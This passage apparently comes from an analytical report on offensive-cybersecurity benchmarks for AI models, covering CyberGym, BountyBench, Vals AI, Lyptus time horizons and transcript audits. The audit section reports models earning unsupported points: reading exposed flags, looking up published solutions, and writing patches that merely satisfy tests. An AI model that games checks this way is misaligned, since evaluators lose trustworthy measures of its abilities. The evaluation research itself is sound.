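A gap of a few percentage points means more near 0 or 100 than near 50, so odds (successes divided by failures) give a fairer comparison. On CyberGym, the odds are 0.666/0.334 = 2.0 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83/0.17 = 4.9 for Mythos Preview, about 2.4 times as high. On ExploitGym with the intended flaw, they are 15/883 and 157/741 respectively, about 12.5 times as high for Mythos Preview.

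A low ceiling on CyberGym could hide some, but not all, of the difference. If only 90 percent of its tasks are solvable, the odds become 0.666/0.234 and 0.83/0.07, and the ratio rises to about 4. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow code execution, and adjusting for that ceiling raises the ExploitGym ratio to about 14.

The better explanation is that CyberGym stops too early in the attack. It gives full credit for triggering a flaw, so two models that are equally good at that will tie even if one is better at the later steps. Cheng and colleagues note that every model they compared on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws, and that the models differed only in what they could do after that.

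Some of the confusion in May arose simply because testers had worked with two versions of Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI points out, and the earlier one really was close to GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* relied partly on results from the UK's AISI, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. AISI's later figures were 6 and 3.

### How high a CyberGym score can go

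Epoch AI puts the highest attainable score at 95 percent, because it found about one in twenty descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects the real maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts, and a model that crashes the program through another bug gets no credit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reported that frontier models cause a crash on more than 95 percent of tasks. If that holds for Mythos Preview, around 12 of the 17 points it lost were for tasks where it caused a crash that didn't meet the test for the described flaw, and only about 5 were for tasks where it caused no crash.

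These lost points should count as failures if the tester wants to know whether a model can follow a bug report precisely, but probably not if the tester is worried about attackers, who have little reason to care which bug works.

The security company depthfirst reached a similar conclusion from its own runs. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* lists failures that say little about the model:

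- limits of the harness
- crash reports that don't match the expected one
- inputs that trigger a different bug
- descriptions that disagree with the patch

It argues that the difference between 90 and 95 percent may mostly reflect how well a system is tuned to the benchmark. depthfirst has built its own internal evaluation, so it may not be neutral, but Epoch AI shares its main complaint.

When CyberGym launched in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9 percent of its tasks. Mythos Preview reached 83 percent ten months later, and several companies now claim scores above 90 percent.

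### Cheap open-weight models near the top

By late 2026, some small open-weight models ranked above larger frontier models on lists of CyberGym scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was listed at about 88 percent and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, at about 95 percent. If MiMo's score is correct and came from single attempts, it solved nearly every task that Epoch AI considers solvable, which would be remarkable for a model that costs about five cents per task on a similar test.

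The public leaderboard's scoring method may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, count a flaw as reproduced if any attempt succeeds, and they list the number of attempts beside each score. Extra attempts can only raise a score, so scores at this end of the scale mean little without the number of attempts.

The harness also affects scores. In the original paper, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses with a budget of about $2 per flaw. None reproduced more than 10 percent of the flaws, but together they reproduced 18.5 percent, because the same model reproduced different flaws in different harnesses. OpenHands, a general programming harness, reproduced more flaws than either of the two designed for CTF challenges. Budgets have also changed. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 under the leaderboard's original cost limit in 2025, but its 2026 cards don't mention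 a limit.

A developer could also train a model on CyberGym's tasks, which have been public since 2025, or on very similar ones. Wang and colleagues found that three models other researchers had trained specially for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, all scored below 2 percent on CyberGym, while the best general model scored 11.9 percent. The SWE-bench training evidently had not carried over to CyberGym, a related benchmark.

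Wang and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised old flaws and found no strong evidence that they had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on flaws disclosed before and after the end of its training data (11.9 and 12.1 percent), while GPT-4.1 scored lower on the newer ones (5.6 percent against 9.7). The check covered two models trained before the benchmark existed, so it can't rule out memorisation in later models.

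### The same kind of flaw, but newer

A better check is to test the models on flaws that CyberGym doesn't contain. Vals AI's *CyberBench*, updated in November 2026, also draws on OSS-Fuzz but uses vulnerabilities from after CyberGym's collection period. It has 60 tasks in which the model must crash a program and 56 in which it must repair one. The crash tasks are harder than CyberGym's Level 1 because the model gets no description of the flaw. All models use the same simple harness, without internet access.

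The top entry of 48, listed as Wonder, scored 80.4 percent. MiMo V2.6 Flash came seventh with 75.4 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came tenth with 73.7 percent. With 116 tasks, the standard error of a score near 75 is about 4 points, so none of these three is clearly better than the others.

This is evidence of real skill. If MiMo's CyberGym score came only from practising on CyberGym's tasks, MiMo should have fallen well behind the frontier models on new ones, and it didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because flaws newer than CyberGym's can still predate a model's training cutoff, and because practice on OSS-Fuzz flaws in general would help on both tests. A drop from 95 to 75 percent doesn't prove overfitting, since the new tasks are harder for all the models.

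Refusals explain some of the surprising order on Vals AI's list, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. The public version of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4 percent and ranks 33 places below MiMo V2.6 Flash. With the access that Anthropic grants to verified security professionals, it scored 74.6 percent and ranks two places below MiMo. GPT-6 Astra's score of 41 percent also seems to reflect refusals much more than failed attempts, since it scored 100 percent on the public version of ExploitBench and spent only about four minutes per task here, a third of the time that GPT-6 Sol took.

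BB Arena tests models on web targets without source code, again using the same harness for every model. Twelve models appear under the same name on both lists.

| Model | Vals AI (%) | BB Arena (solved of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.5 | 0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.7 | 21 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 72.9 | 12 |
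| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 72.7 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.1 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 69.5 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 67.9 | 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.7 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 22 |

The Pearson correlation is −0.63, so models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. I wouldn't conclude that the two skills conflict.

Opus 5 probably lost points to refusals on Vals AI's test, as Opus 5.5 did, but BB Arena recorded no refusals by Opus 5. Haiku 5.5 spent half an hour per task on Vals AI's test but two and a half minutes per target on BB Arena, where it seems to have stopped early. Without Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, the correlation is −0.45, with a 95 percent interval from −0.84 to 0.25. The Vals AI scores are also so close together that chance could explain much of their ranking.

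A good score on Vals AI's memory-error tasks does not appear to predict success on BB Arena's websites. MiMo V2.6 Flash solved 6 of those and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, a gap of about three standard errors, although MiMo had the higher listed score on CyberGym. MiMo's skill at crashing C programs is probably real, but it is narrow, and its lead over frontier models on CyberGym is probably due in large part to refusals, the number of attempts and tuning.

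### Does CyberGym predict the discovery of new flaws?

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with the ability to find unknown flaws in real software. They base this on a trial in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each searched the latest code of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, with no hint that any particular flaw existed.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
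| Crashes triggered | 16 | 56 |
| Confirmed new flaws | 7 | 22 |
| Flaws that the other model missed | 3 | 18 |

The trial is good evidence that GPT-5 finds more flaws than GPT-4.1. GPT-5 found 18 of the 21 flaws that only one of the two models found. If the models were equally good and the flaws independent, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 600 trials.

Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 gives hardly any evidence of a correlation between the two tests. Two points always lie on a straight line, so any two models with different scores on both tests give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, and it is 1 whenever the same model scores higher on both. GPT-5 is also newer and generally more capable, so a mathematics exam on which it beat GPT-4.1 would correlate just as perfectly with the discovery of flaws.

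Wang and colleagues explain in their paper why nobody has done this with ten or twenty models. Finding unknown flaws depends heavily on luck, so researchers who study automated bug-finding recommend 30 runs of 24 hours on each target. The computing time required was one of their reasons for building CyberGym around known flaws.

Records of flaws found in practice don't settle the question either. Just after selected companies got access to Mythos Preview, Epoch AI found that 21 organisations had published 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a file-transfer program that developers had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found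 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model searched better than the earlier tools, although its CyberGym score was the highest Anthropic had reported.

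## BountyBench: the order of agents changes with the task set on the same bugs

Cybench and CyberGym differ in both their targets and their tasks, but in BountyBench only the task changes. Zhang and colleagues had the same agents (each a model together with its harness) find, exploit and repair the same 40 bugs.

### Eight agents, three jobs

Three of the eight agents in the 2025 paper ran in coding tools from AI companies. One used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two used OpenAI's Codex CLI, one with o4-mini and one with o3 at its high reasoning setting. The other five ran in a custom harness that Zhang and colleagues modeled on their Cybench agent. In this harness, the model issues a shell command, receives the output, updates its memory and repeats, for at most 50 model calls.

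Each agent had up to three attempts at every task, so the scores are closer to pass@3 than to pass@1. In Detect, the agent had to find and exploit a flaw without a hint, while in Exploit and Patch it had details of the flaw.

| Agent | Detect (%) | Exploit (%) | Patch (%) | Bounties detected | Bounties patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 | $1,350 | $13,862 |
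| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | $3,720 | $14,152 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0 | 32.5 | 90.0 | $2,400 | $14,422 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | $1,025 | $11,285 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | $0 | $4,420 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | $1,080 | $3,832 |
| Custom, DeepSeek R1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 | $125 | $4,318 |
| Custom, o3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 | $0 | $3,216 |

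The dollar columns add up the rewards that companies originally paid for the flaws an agent detected or patched. Exploit has no dollar value, because bounty programmes pay people for reporting and fixing flaws. Ranking agents by dollars barely changes the order on Patch but matters more on Detect, where Gemini 2.5 Pro found one flaw worth more than the two the custom Claude agent found. Memory is unlikely to explain most of the detections, because $7,920 of the $9,700 in bounties for detected flaws was for flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

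The eight agents succeeded at Detect in only 13 of 320 agent-task combinations. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents the general category of the weakness, the value of detected bounties rose to $18,705. Adding the title of the bug report helped further, and providing the full report turns the task into Exploit. Many agents tied when they had little information, but their scores spread out as they received more.

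### Exploit scores against Patch scores

Zhang and colleagues publish no correlations, so the ones below are this reference's own, calculated from the table. There are ties in both columns, so the Spearman correlation again comes from applying the Pearson formula to the ranks:

ρ = 5.25 / √(41.5 × 41) = 0.13

Of the 28 pairs of agents, 14 have the same order on Exploit and Patch, 11 have the opposite order, and 3 tie on one of the two. In the clearest reversal, the custom Claude agent leads Codex CLI with o4-mini by 35 points on Exploit and trails it by 30 on Patch. Each gap is more than three standard errors.

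With eight agents, the 95 percent interval for ρ runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and ρ depends heavily on which agents are included. The first row below uses the five agents in the original May 2025 release. In that release, Zhang and colleagues reported that the custom agents exploited 40 to 67.5 percent of the flaws and patched 45 to 60 percent.

| Agents included | Rank correlation of Exploit and Patch |
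|---|---|
| The five in the first release | −0.10 |
| All eight | 0.13 |
| All except Codex CLI with o4-mini | 0.63 |
| The five custom agents | 0.71 |

The last row suggests that models that are better at exploiting also tend to be better at patching when they all have the same tools, though this result would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two tasks were unrelated. Ten of the 11 reversed pairs involve Claude Code or Codex CLI.

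Detect scores correlate with Patch scores at 0.88 but with Exploit scores at only 0.24, which is odd, since Detect also requires a working exploit. I wouldn't read much into this because there were only 13 successes, and 9 of them came from the three agents in company tools.

### How much is the model and how much the harness

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each ran in two harnesses. The table shows the change in percentage points when each model moved from the custom harness to its developer's own tool.

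| Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | −10 | +27.5 |
| o3 | +12.5 | +10 | +55 |

The Patch gains are about three standard errors for Claude and six for o3. The Exploit scores change by four flaws in opposite directions, which could easily be chance. The Claude comparison is slightly unequal because the custom agent used the model's extended-thinking mode.

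Across all eight agents, the type of harness (company tool or custom) accounts for 90 percent of the variance in Patch scores but less than 1 percent of the variance in Exploit scores. The Patch ranking therefore mostly reflects the type of harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the company tools, which have special commands for reading and editing files, help with changing code but may add needless complexity to writing an exploit.

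The choice of tooling also affects comparisons between models. In the custom harness, Claude beats o3 by 30 points on Exploit and 25 on Patch. In the companies' tools, Claude's lead on Exploit shrinks to 10 points, and the order on Patch reverses, with o3 patching one more flaw than Claude.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gives a more recent example, from a benchmark of flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.8 percent at detecting flaws in one harness and 30.8 percent in another, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35.0 percent in the first. Opus 4.5 therefore ranks above or below Gemini's score depending on which harness Opus uses. The evidence is weak because some runs timed out before the agent submitted anything.

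### What refusals did to the scores

In Codex CLI, o3 refused 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.37 percent in the custom harness. o4-mini, which ran only in Codex CLI, refused 11.2 percent of the time, and the other five agents never refused. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the instructions. Codex CLI's system prompt tells the model to be safe and limits what it may do, while the custom harness introduces the model as a cybersecurity expert attempting a bug bounty.

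How much refusals lowered an agent's score depends on whether it refused the same tasks every time. If each of o4-mini's attempts had an independent 11.2 percent chance of refusal, it would refuse all three attempts at a task only about once in 700 tasks, and its score would barely change. If it instead refused the same 11.2 percent of tasks on every attempt, and would otherwise have solved them all, its Exploit score without refusals would have been about 44 percent. Under the same assumptions, Codex CLI with o3 would have scored about 62 percent, and the rank correlation between Exploit and Patch would rise from 0.13 to 0.65.

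That calculation applies each agent's overall refusal rate to the Exploit tasks. If refusals were more common on Exploit tasks than on Patch tasks, which seems likely, the loss could be larger. Refusals could explain anywhere from almost none to most of the disagreement between the two columns.

### Later results, and what counts as a repair

For the NeurIPS conference version, Zhang and colleagues added two custom agents, which run Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The best scores didn't change, but the lowest scores among custom agents fell to 17.5 percent on Exploit and 25 percent on Patch. If one agent got both of these low scores, adding it to the original eight raises the rank correlation to 0.39, because it comes last on both tasks.

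A Stanford measurement database also has task-by-task results from Zhang and colleagues for the same ten agents. These results can't be used to rank the agents because they cover only 28 percent of the agent-task combinations, and nearly all of them are successes. Seven agents, including Llama 4 Maverick, have a 100 percent success rate in the database, while Claude Code has the lowest rate, at 91 percent.

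Newer models have been tested on patching in other benchmarks, but their scores are often too high to tell them apart. According to *PatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 97.3 percent of the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs, with at most $5 per task. In BountyBench, the patching scores of the three agents in company tools were already within one flaw of each other. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* left out patching because most of the difficulty lay in finding the smart-contract flaws. GPT-5.2 had repaired 90.2 percent of them when told which mechanism was broken.

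A high Patch score may also mean that the check was easy to pass. *PatchBench* warns that a repair can stop the one attack used for grading without removing the flaw, or can break something else. It also warns that an agent may remember the developers' own fix. BountyBench also tests the software's normal functions, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad patch can still pass.

Vals AI uses a stricter check, comparing the patched program with the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs. In one of its examples, from the XML library libxml2, DeepSeek V4 Flash's patch addressed a symptom and failed, while GPT-5.5 passed by fixing the underlying memory-management bug.

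Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used an even stricter standard in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complex flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates, often because they closed only some of the routes or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests. Six flaws chosen for their complexity can't give a typical success rate, but they show how far a model's success rate can fall when the grader tests more than one attack.

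### How well a CTF score could match all three

If a CTF suite ranked the eight BountyBench agents exactly as Exploit does, its rank correlation with Patch would be 0.13, the same as Exploit's. A suite with a different order could do better on Patch, but only by doing worse on Exploit. When two benchmarks correlate at ρ, the highest correlation that a third test can have with both at once is

√[(1 + ρ)/2]

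For Exploit and Patch this gives √(1.13/2) = 0.75. A suite that did better on Exploit, with a correlation of 0.90, could reach at most

0.90 × 0.13 + √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.13²)] = 0.55

on Patch. No CTF suite, however well its authors designed it, could match both orders closely for these eight agents. A correlation of 0.75 with each would still make it a fairly useful rough guide.

A tester who wants to know whether a model is dangerous could reasonably ignore the Patch scores, since patching matters less to that question. But Detect and Exploit are both attacks, and they limit a CTF suite almost as much, to 0.79. The limit for the agents' underlying abilities may well be higher, because the Detect scores rest on so few successes that they are very noisy. In the custom harness alone, the limit for Exploit and Patch is 0.92, so using the same harness for every agent removes much of the problem.

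DeepSeek R1 is the only BountyBench model in CAISI's 2025 Cybench table. It came last of seven on Cybench, with 16.7 percent, and tied for sixth of eight on Exploit, with 37.5 percent. One model can't give a correlation, and the two scores aren't directly comparable. CAISI used its own harness and apparently averaged over attempts, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three attempts in a harness derived from Cybench's. Running all five custom agents on Cybench with the same harness and attempt limit would give five pairs of scores, but the confidence interval for the correlation would still be very wide.

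## Lyptus Research: CTF and real-vulnerability tasks compared by human working time

Real vulnerabilities often take people longer to work through than CTF puzzles. If a model solves 90 percent of a CTF suite and 50 percent of a real-vulnerability benchmark, the lower score may therefore be due to longer tasks rather than to real software being harder for the model. Separating these explanations requires comparing puzzles and real flaws that take people equally long. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on both kinds of task in early 2026 and labelled the tasks with human working time.

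### From working time to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software engineering. Researchers first measure or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 percent.

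Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied this method to hacking and gives the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. The formula comes from item response theory, which normally estimates difficulty from the pattern of solved and unsolved tasks. METR used human time instead. If β is the logarithm of the human time t, and θ is the logarithm of the horizon h, the formula becomes

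P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

With a horizon of three hours and a = 1, a model succeeds on 95 percent of ten-minute tasks, 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of three-hour tasks and 25 percent of nine-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of up to 45 minutes, so horizons for different success rates aren't comparable.

### From six minutes to three hours

In mid-2025, Peters, a software engineer, used five task sets for a hobby project. Two consisted of short terminal commands, and the other three were the CTF suites InterCode-CTF (for beginners), NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The best models had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every 5 months.

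All the long tasks in that study were CTF challenges. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gave this as a reason to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and announced that Jack Payne would lead the extension. Lyptus used all seven sets. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), it published 291 tasks, with transcripts of completed work and time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and the open-weight GLM-5.

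With 2 million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours. Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Both leading models were above both trend lines. GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed models.

Progress alone can't explain the jump from 6 minutes to 3 hours. Peters's best models came out between April and June 2025. Working back from 3.2 hours at one doubling per 5.7 months gives about an hour for a model from April 2025, roughly ten times what Peters measured. Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls per CTF challenge, made only one attempt at each, and estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), which drew on a single CTF competition in March 2025, also put the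 horizon at about an hour. The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and growth over time within one study is more informative.

That growth may not be specific to hacking. AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons on its short hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it gave METR's figure for software tasks as 4.2 months. Peters suspects that the same general improvements in AI drive both trends. CAISI's 2025 results also suggest this, since scores on a programming test matched CVE-Bench scores at least as well as Cybench scores did.

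### What the larger token budget measured

GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed 10 million tokens, The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt at those tasks and kept its earlier successes.

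A second attempt raises the success rate even without extra tokens. If two independent attempts each have a 29 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds about half the time. On the curve with a = 1, a model with a 3.1-hour horizon has a 29 percent chance on tasks of about 7.5 hours, so second attempts alone could have moved the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours. The real effect was probably smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, but some of the apparent benefit of more tokens may have come from the second attempt.

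The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the summary's list takes a person 6.8 hours.

### One curve for two kinds of task

The summary gives the following ranges of human time for the seven sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Plain instructions turned into commands | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
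| InterCode-CTF | Beginners' CTF puzzles | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | University CTF puzzles | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | Professional CTF puzzles | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Real flaws in web applications | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Real memory errors | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

These ranges need some caution. Cybench's first solve times run from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, but the summary gives a much narrower range without explanation. The professionals may have revised the times, or Lyptus may have used only some of the tasks.

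If the ranges are right, the two kinds of task overlap only between about 2.4 and 6.5 hours. A model with a 20-minute horizon starts failing most tasks at lengths far below 2.4 hours, so its horizon comes almost entirely from terminal commands and CTF puzzles. Real vulnerabilities begin to affect the estimate only for models with horizons near three hours, such as Opus 4.6. The trend since 2024 therefore partly compares older models' results on puzzles with newer models' results on a mix of puzzles and real vulnerabilities. If real vulnerabilities are harder for models than puzzles that take humans the same time, including them lowers the newest horizons and makes progress look slower than it was on puzzles alone.

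A single horizon can also hide a large gap between the two kinds. Take an invented model with a 6-hour horizon on CTF puzzles and a 1.5-hour horizon on real vulnerabilities, again with a = 1:

| Human time | Success on CTF puzzles | Success on real vulnerabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 60% | 73% |
| 3 hours | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 20% | 35% |

With equal numbers of each kind of task, this model's overall horizon is 3 hours. A model with the two columns swapped would have the same overall horizon, as would a model that does equally well on both kinds. The headline results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex are consistent with all three possibilities.

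### Equal length in published scores

Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6 allow a rough comparison between tasks that take people similar amounts of time. Opus 4.6 got a full score on Cybench, so it solved even the longest puzzles, whatever their labeled times. It scored 67 percent on CyberGym, or 74 percent in a later run, and Lyptus's CyberGym tasks take people between 2.8 and 6.5 hours. The gap is similar for Mythos Preview, which solved all six AISI tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but 83 percent of CyberGym.

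Both models did worse on CyberGym than on puzzles that take people about as long or longer. CyberGym's vague task descriptions could explain only about 5 of the 17 points that Mythos Preview lost, and a smaller share of Opus 4.6's shortfall. Remembering the puzzles could also have raised the models' CTF scores, because solutions to old challenges are often public. Peters cites analyses in which such contamination raised accuracy by up to about 14 points on some tests and not at all on others.

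Peters reports that GPT-5 scored 40 percent on CVE-Bench and 27 percent on OpenAI's CTF challenges, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80 and 76 percent. Both models did better on CVE-Bench's real vulnerabilities, even though they had 12 attempts at each CTF challenge. OpenAI's challenges are a filtered subset of NYU CTF Bench, where human working times overlap with CVE-Bench's, but nobody has matched the tasks one by one.

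GPT-5.3-Codex later scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench in OpenAI's tests. Its Lyptus horizon of 3.1 hours is within the range of human times for CVE-Bench tasks, so the curve would predict a score closer to 50 percent. Either the model performed much better in OpenAI's set-up, or CVE-Bench tasks are easier for models than their human times suggest. At most, these scores support the claim that CyberGym is harder for models than CTF puzzles of similar length, while CVE-Bench may not be. If so, a task's difficulty for models would depend less on whether the flaw is real than on what the model has to do with it.

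Lyptus's token limit could widen a gap between CTF and CyberGym scores. The average CyberGym codebase has about 390,000 lines. At ten tokens per line, reading all of it would take nearly 4 million tokens, about twice the standard limit. A model can search for the relevant files instead, but it has fewer tokens to spare for mistakes than on a CTF puzzle with eight files.

### Whose working time

The comparison also depends on human times measuring the same thing on both kinds of task. For Cybench, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each challenge, then used these times as reference points for estimating the other CTF times. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the fastest of many teams doesn't represent a typical expert. Peters agreed and thought this could explain much of why the horizons were so short.

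This effect can greatly distort a comparison with real vulnerabilities. Suppose a puzzle takes a typical professional 9 hours but is labeled a three-hour task because the fastest team solved it in 3. A model with a true horizon of 3 hours on every kind of task, and a = 1, would solve 25 percent of such puzzles and 50 percent of real vulnerabilities that take a professional 3 hours. Its success rate would be twice as high on the real vulnerabilities only because of how the puzzles were labeled.

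Competition times can also overstate or understate the work a challenge takes. A team may spend its first hours on other challenges while the clock runs. Several team members may also work on one challenge together, so the recorded time is less than their total working time.

Real vulnerabilities have no solve times from a competition, so someone has to attempt each task or estimate how long it would take. An automated service found CyberGym's flaws, for example, so there is no record of how long a person would have needed. AISI had experts attempt just over a third of its own tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low.

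Even perfectly accurate human working times would not measure how hard a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Models read large, unfamiliar codebases much faster than people do. If reading accounts for most of the hours on a real vulnerability, models should do better there than on a puzzle that takes people just as long but depends on one clever idea. If the hours go into trying one input after another with little feedback, models might do worse.

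### What a direct test needs

The Decoder reports that Lyptus's data are on GitHub and Hugging Face. To compare the two kinds of task, an analyst needs a record of every attempt, with the model, the task set, the human time, whether someone measured or estimated that time, the tokens used and the result. One extra term in the curve then captures the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a(θ − β) + c]))

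For CTF puzzles, c is zero. For real vulnerabilities, a negative c means that models succeed less often than on puzzles that take people the same time. In the invented example above, c is −1.39, so a real vulnerability is as hard for models as a puzzle that takes people four times as long.

If c is the same for every model, real flaws are harder for all of them, but the models keep their order, and a tester could forecast one score from the other with a fixed correction. The order changes only if c differs between models. Suppose model A has a CTF horizon of 6 hours and model B has one of 3 hours. If c is −1.39 for A and zero for B, A's horizon on real vulnerabilities is 1.5 hours and B's is still 3, so B ranks above A.

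Only tasks in the overlapping range can show this, and there may be too few of them for a precise answer. For one model with a success rate near 50 percent, detecting a 30-point gap takes about 21 tasks of each kind. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 190 of each, or 380 in total, and the whole collection has only 291.

Lyptus has 12 useful models, compared with CAISI's seven, even without GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are too weak to provide much evidence about long tasks. A correlation of 0.80 between CTF and real-vulnerability scores would have a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.94 with 12 models, versus 0.11 to 0.97 with seven. However, nine of the 12 come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and their releases span two years of rapid progress, so a high correlation could again largely reflect release dates. Comparing models released within a few months of each other, such as Opus 4.6, Sonnet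 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5, would avoid that problem but leave only four.

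## Audits of how models earn their points

A hacking test awards points when a model submits the right flag or produces the right effect on the target, regardless of how the model did it. Suppose model A earns 50 points on a CTF suite by attacking the targets, while model B earns 40 that way and another 15 by copying answers from the internet. B leads 55 to 50, but A will probably do better on real software whose flaws nobody has written up. The two tests would then rank the models differently even if both depend on the same skill. Several groups have reviewed transcripts of test runs to find out how many points the models earned by attacking the targets.

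### Where 1,056 flags came from

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an auditing tool called CTF-ABACUS and applies it to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. The challenges come from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, the hacking practice site Hack The Box and a small collection called CTFTiny. Three of the models are American (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three are Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2). All six ran in the same harness, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

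The tool orders the actions in a run, finds where the flag first appears, and records whether it came from the target, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. A judge model then looks for the first action that exploited the target. If that action came before the flag, the flag counts as the result of a demonstrated attack. If the flag came from the target with no attack before it, the tool labels it exposed, meaning the model could simply read it. Human experts decided the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning.

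| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in reasoning, confirmed by experts | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed flag, no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2 percent of flags that had no support.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judged every run, and the figures above use Claude's labels. Security researchers then judged 92 cases again without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the demonstrated-attack labels (consistent with 72 of 77 cases) and 86.7 percent of the exposed-flag labels (consistent with 13 of 15, a very small sample). If the researchers were right whenever they disagreed, and the sample was typical, about 50 of the 770 demonstrated attacks were not real and about 20 of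 the 151 exposed flags were earned. The unsupported share would then be 19 percent.

The share ranged from 8.6 percent on CTFTiny to 31.0 percent on Cybench. The set-up may account for some of the Cybench figure. In one run that Milner and colleagues describe, Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target and then found the organisers' published solution online. The six models recovered a median of only 36 percent of Cybench flags, although the older Opus 4.6 got nearly all of them in Anthropic's tests. The $3 limit or connection faults could explain the low median.

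### What rescoring did to the order

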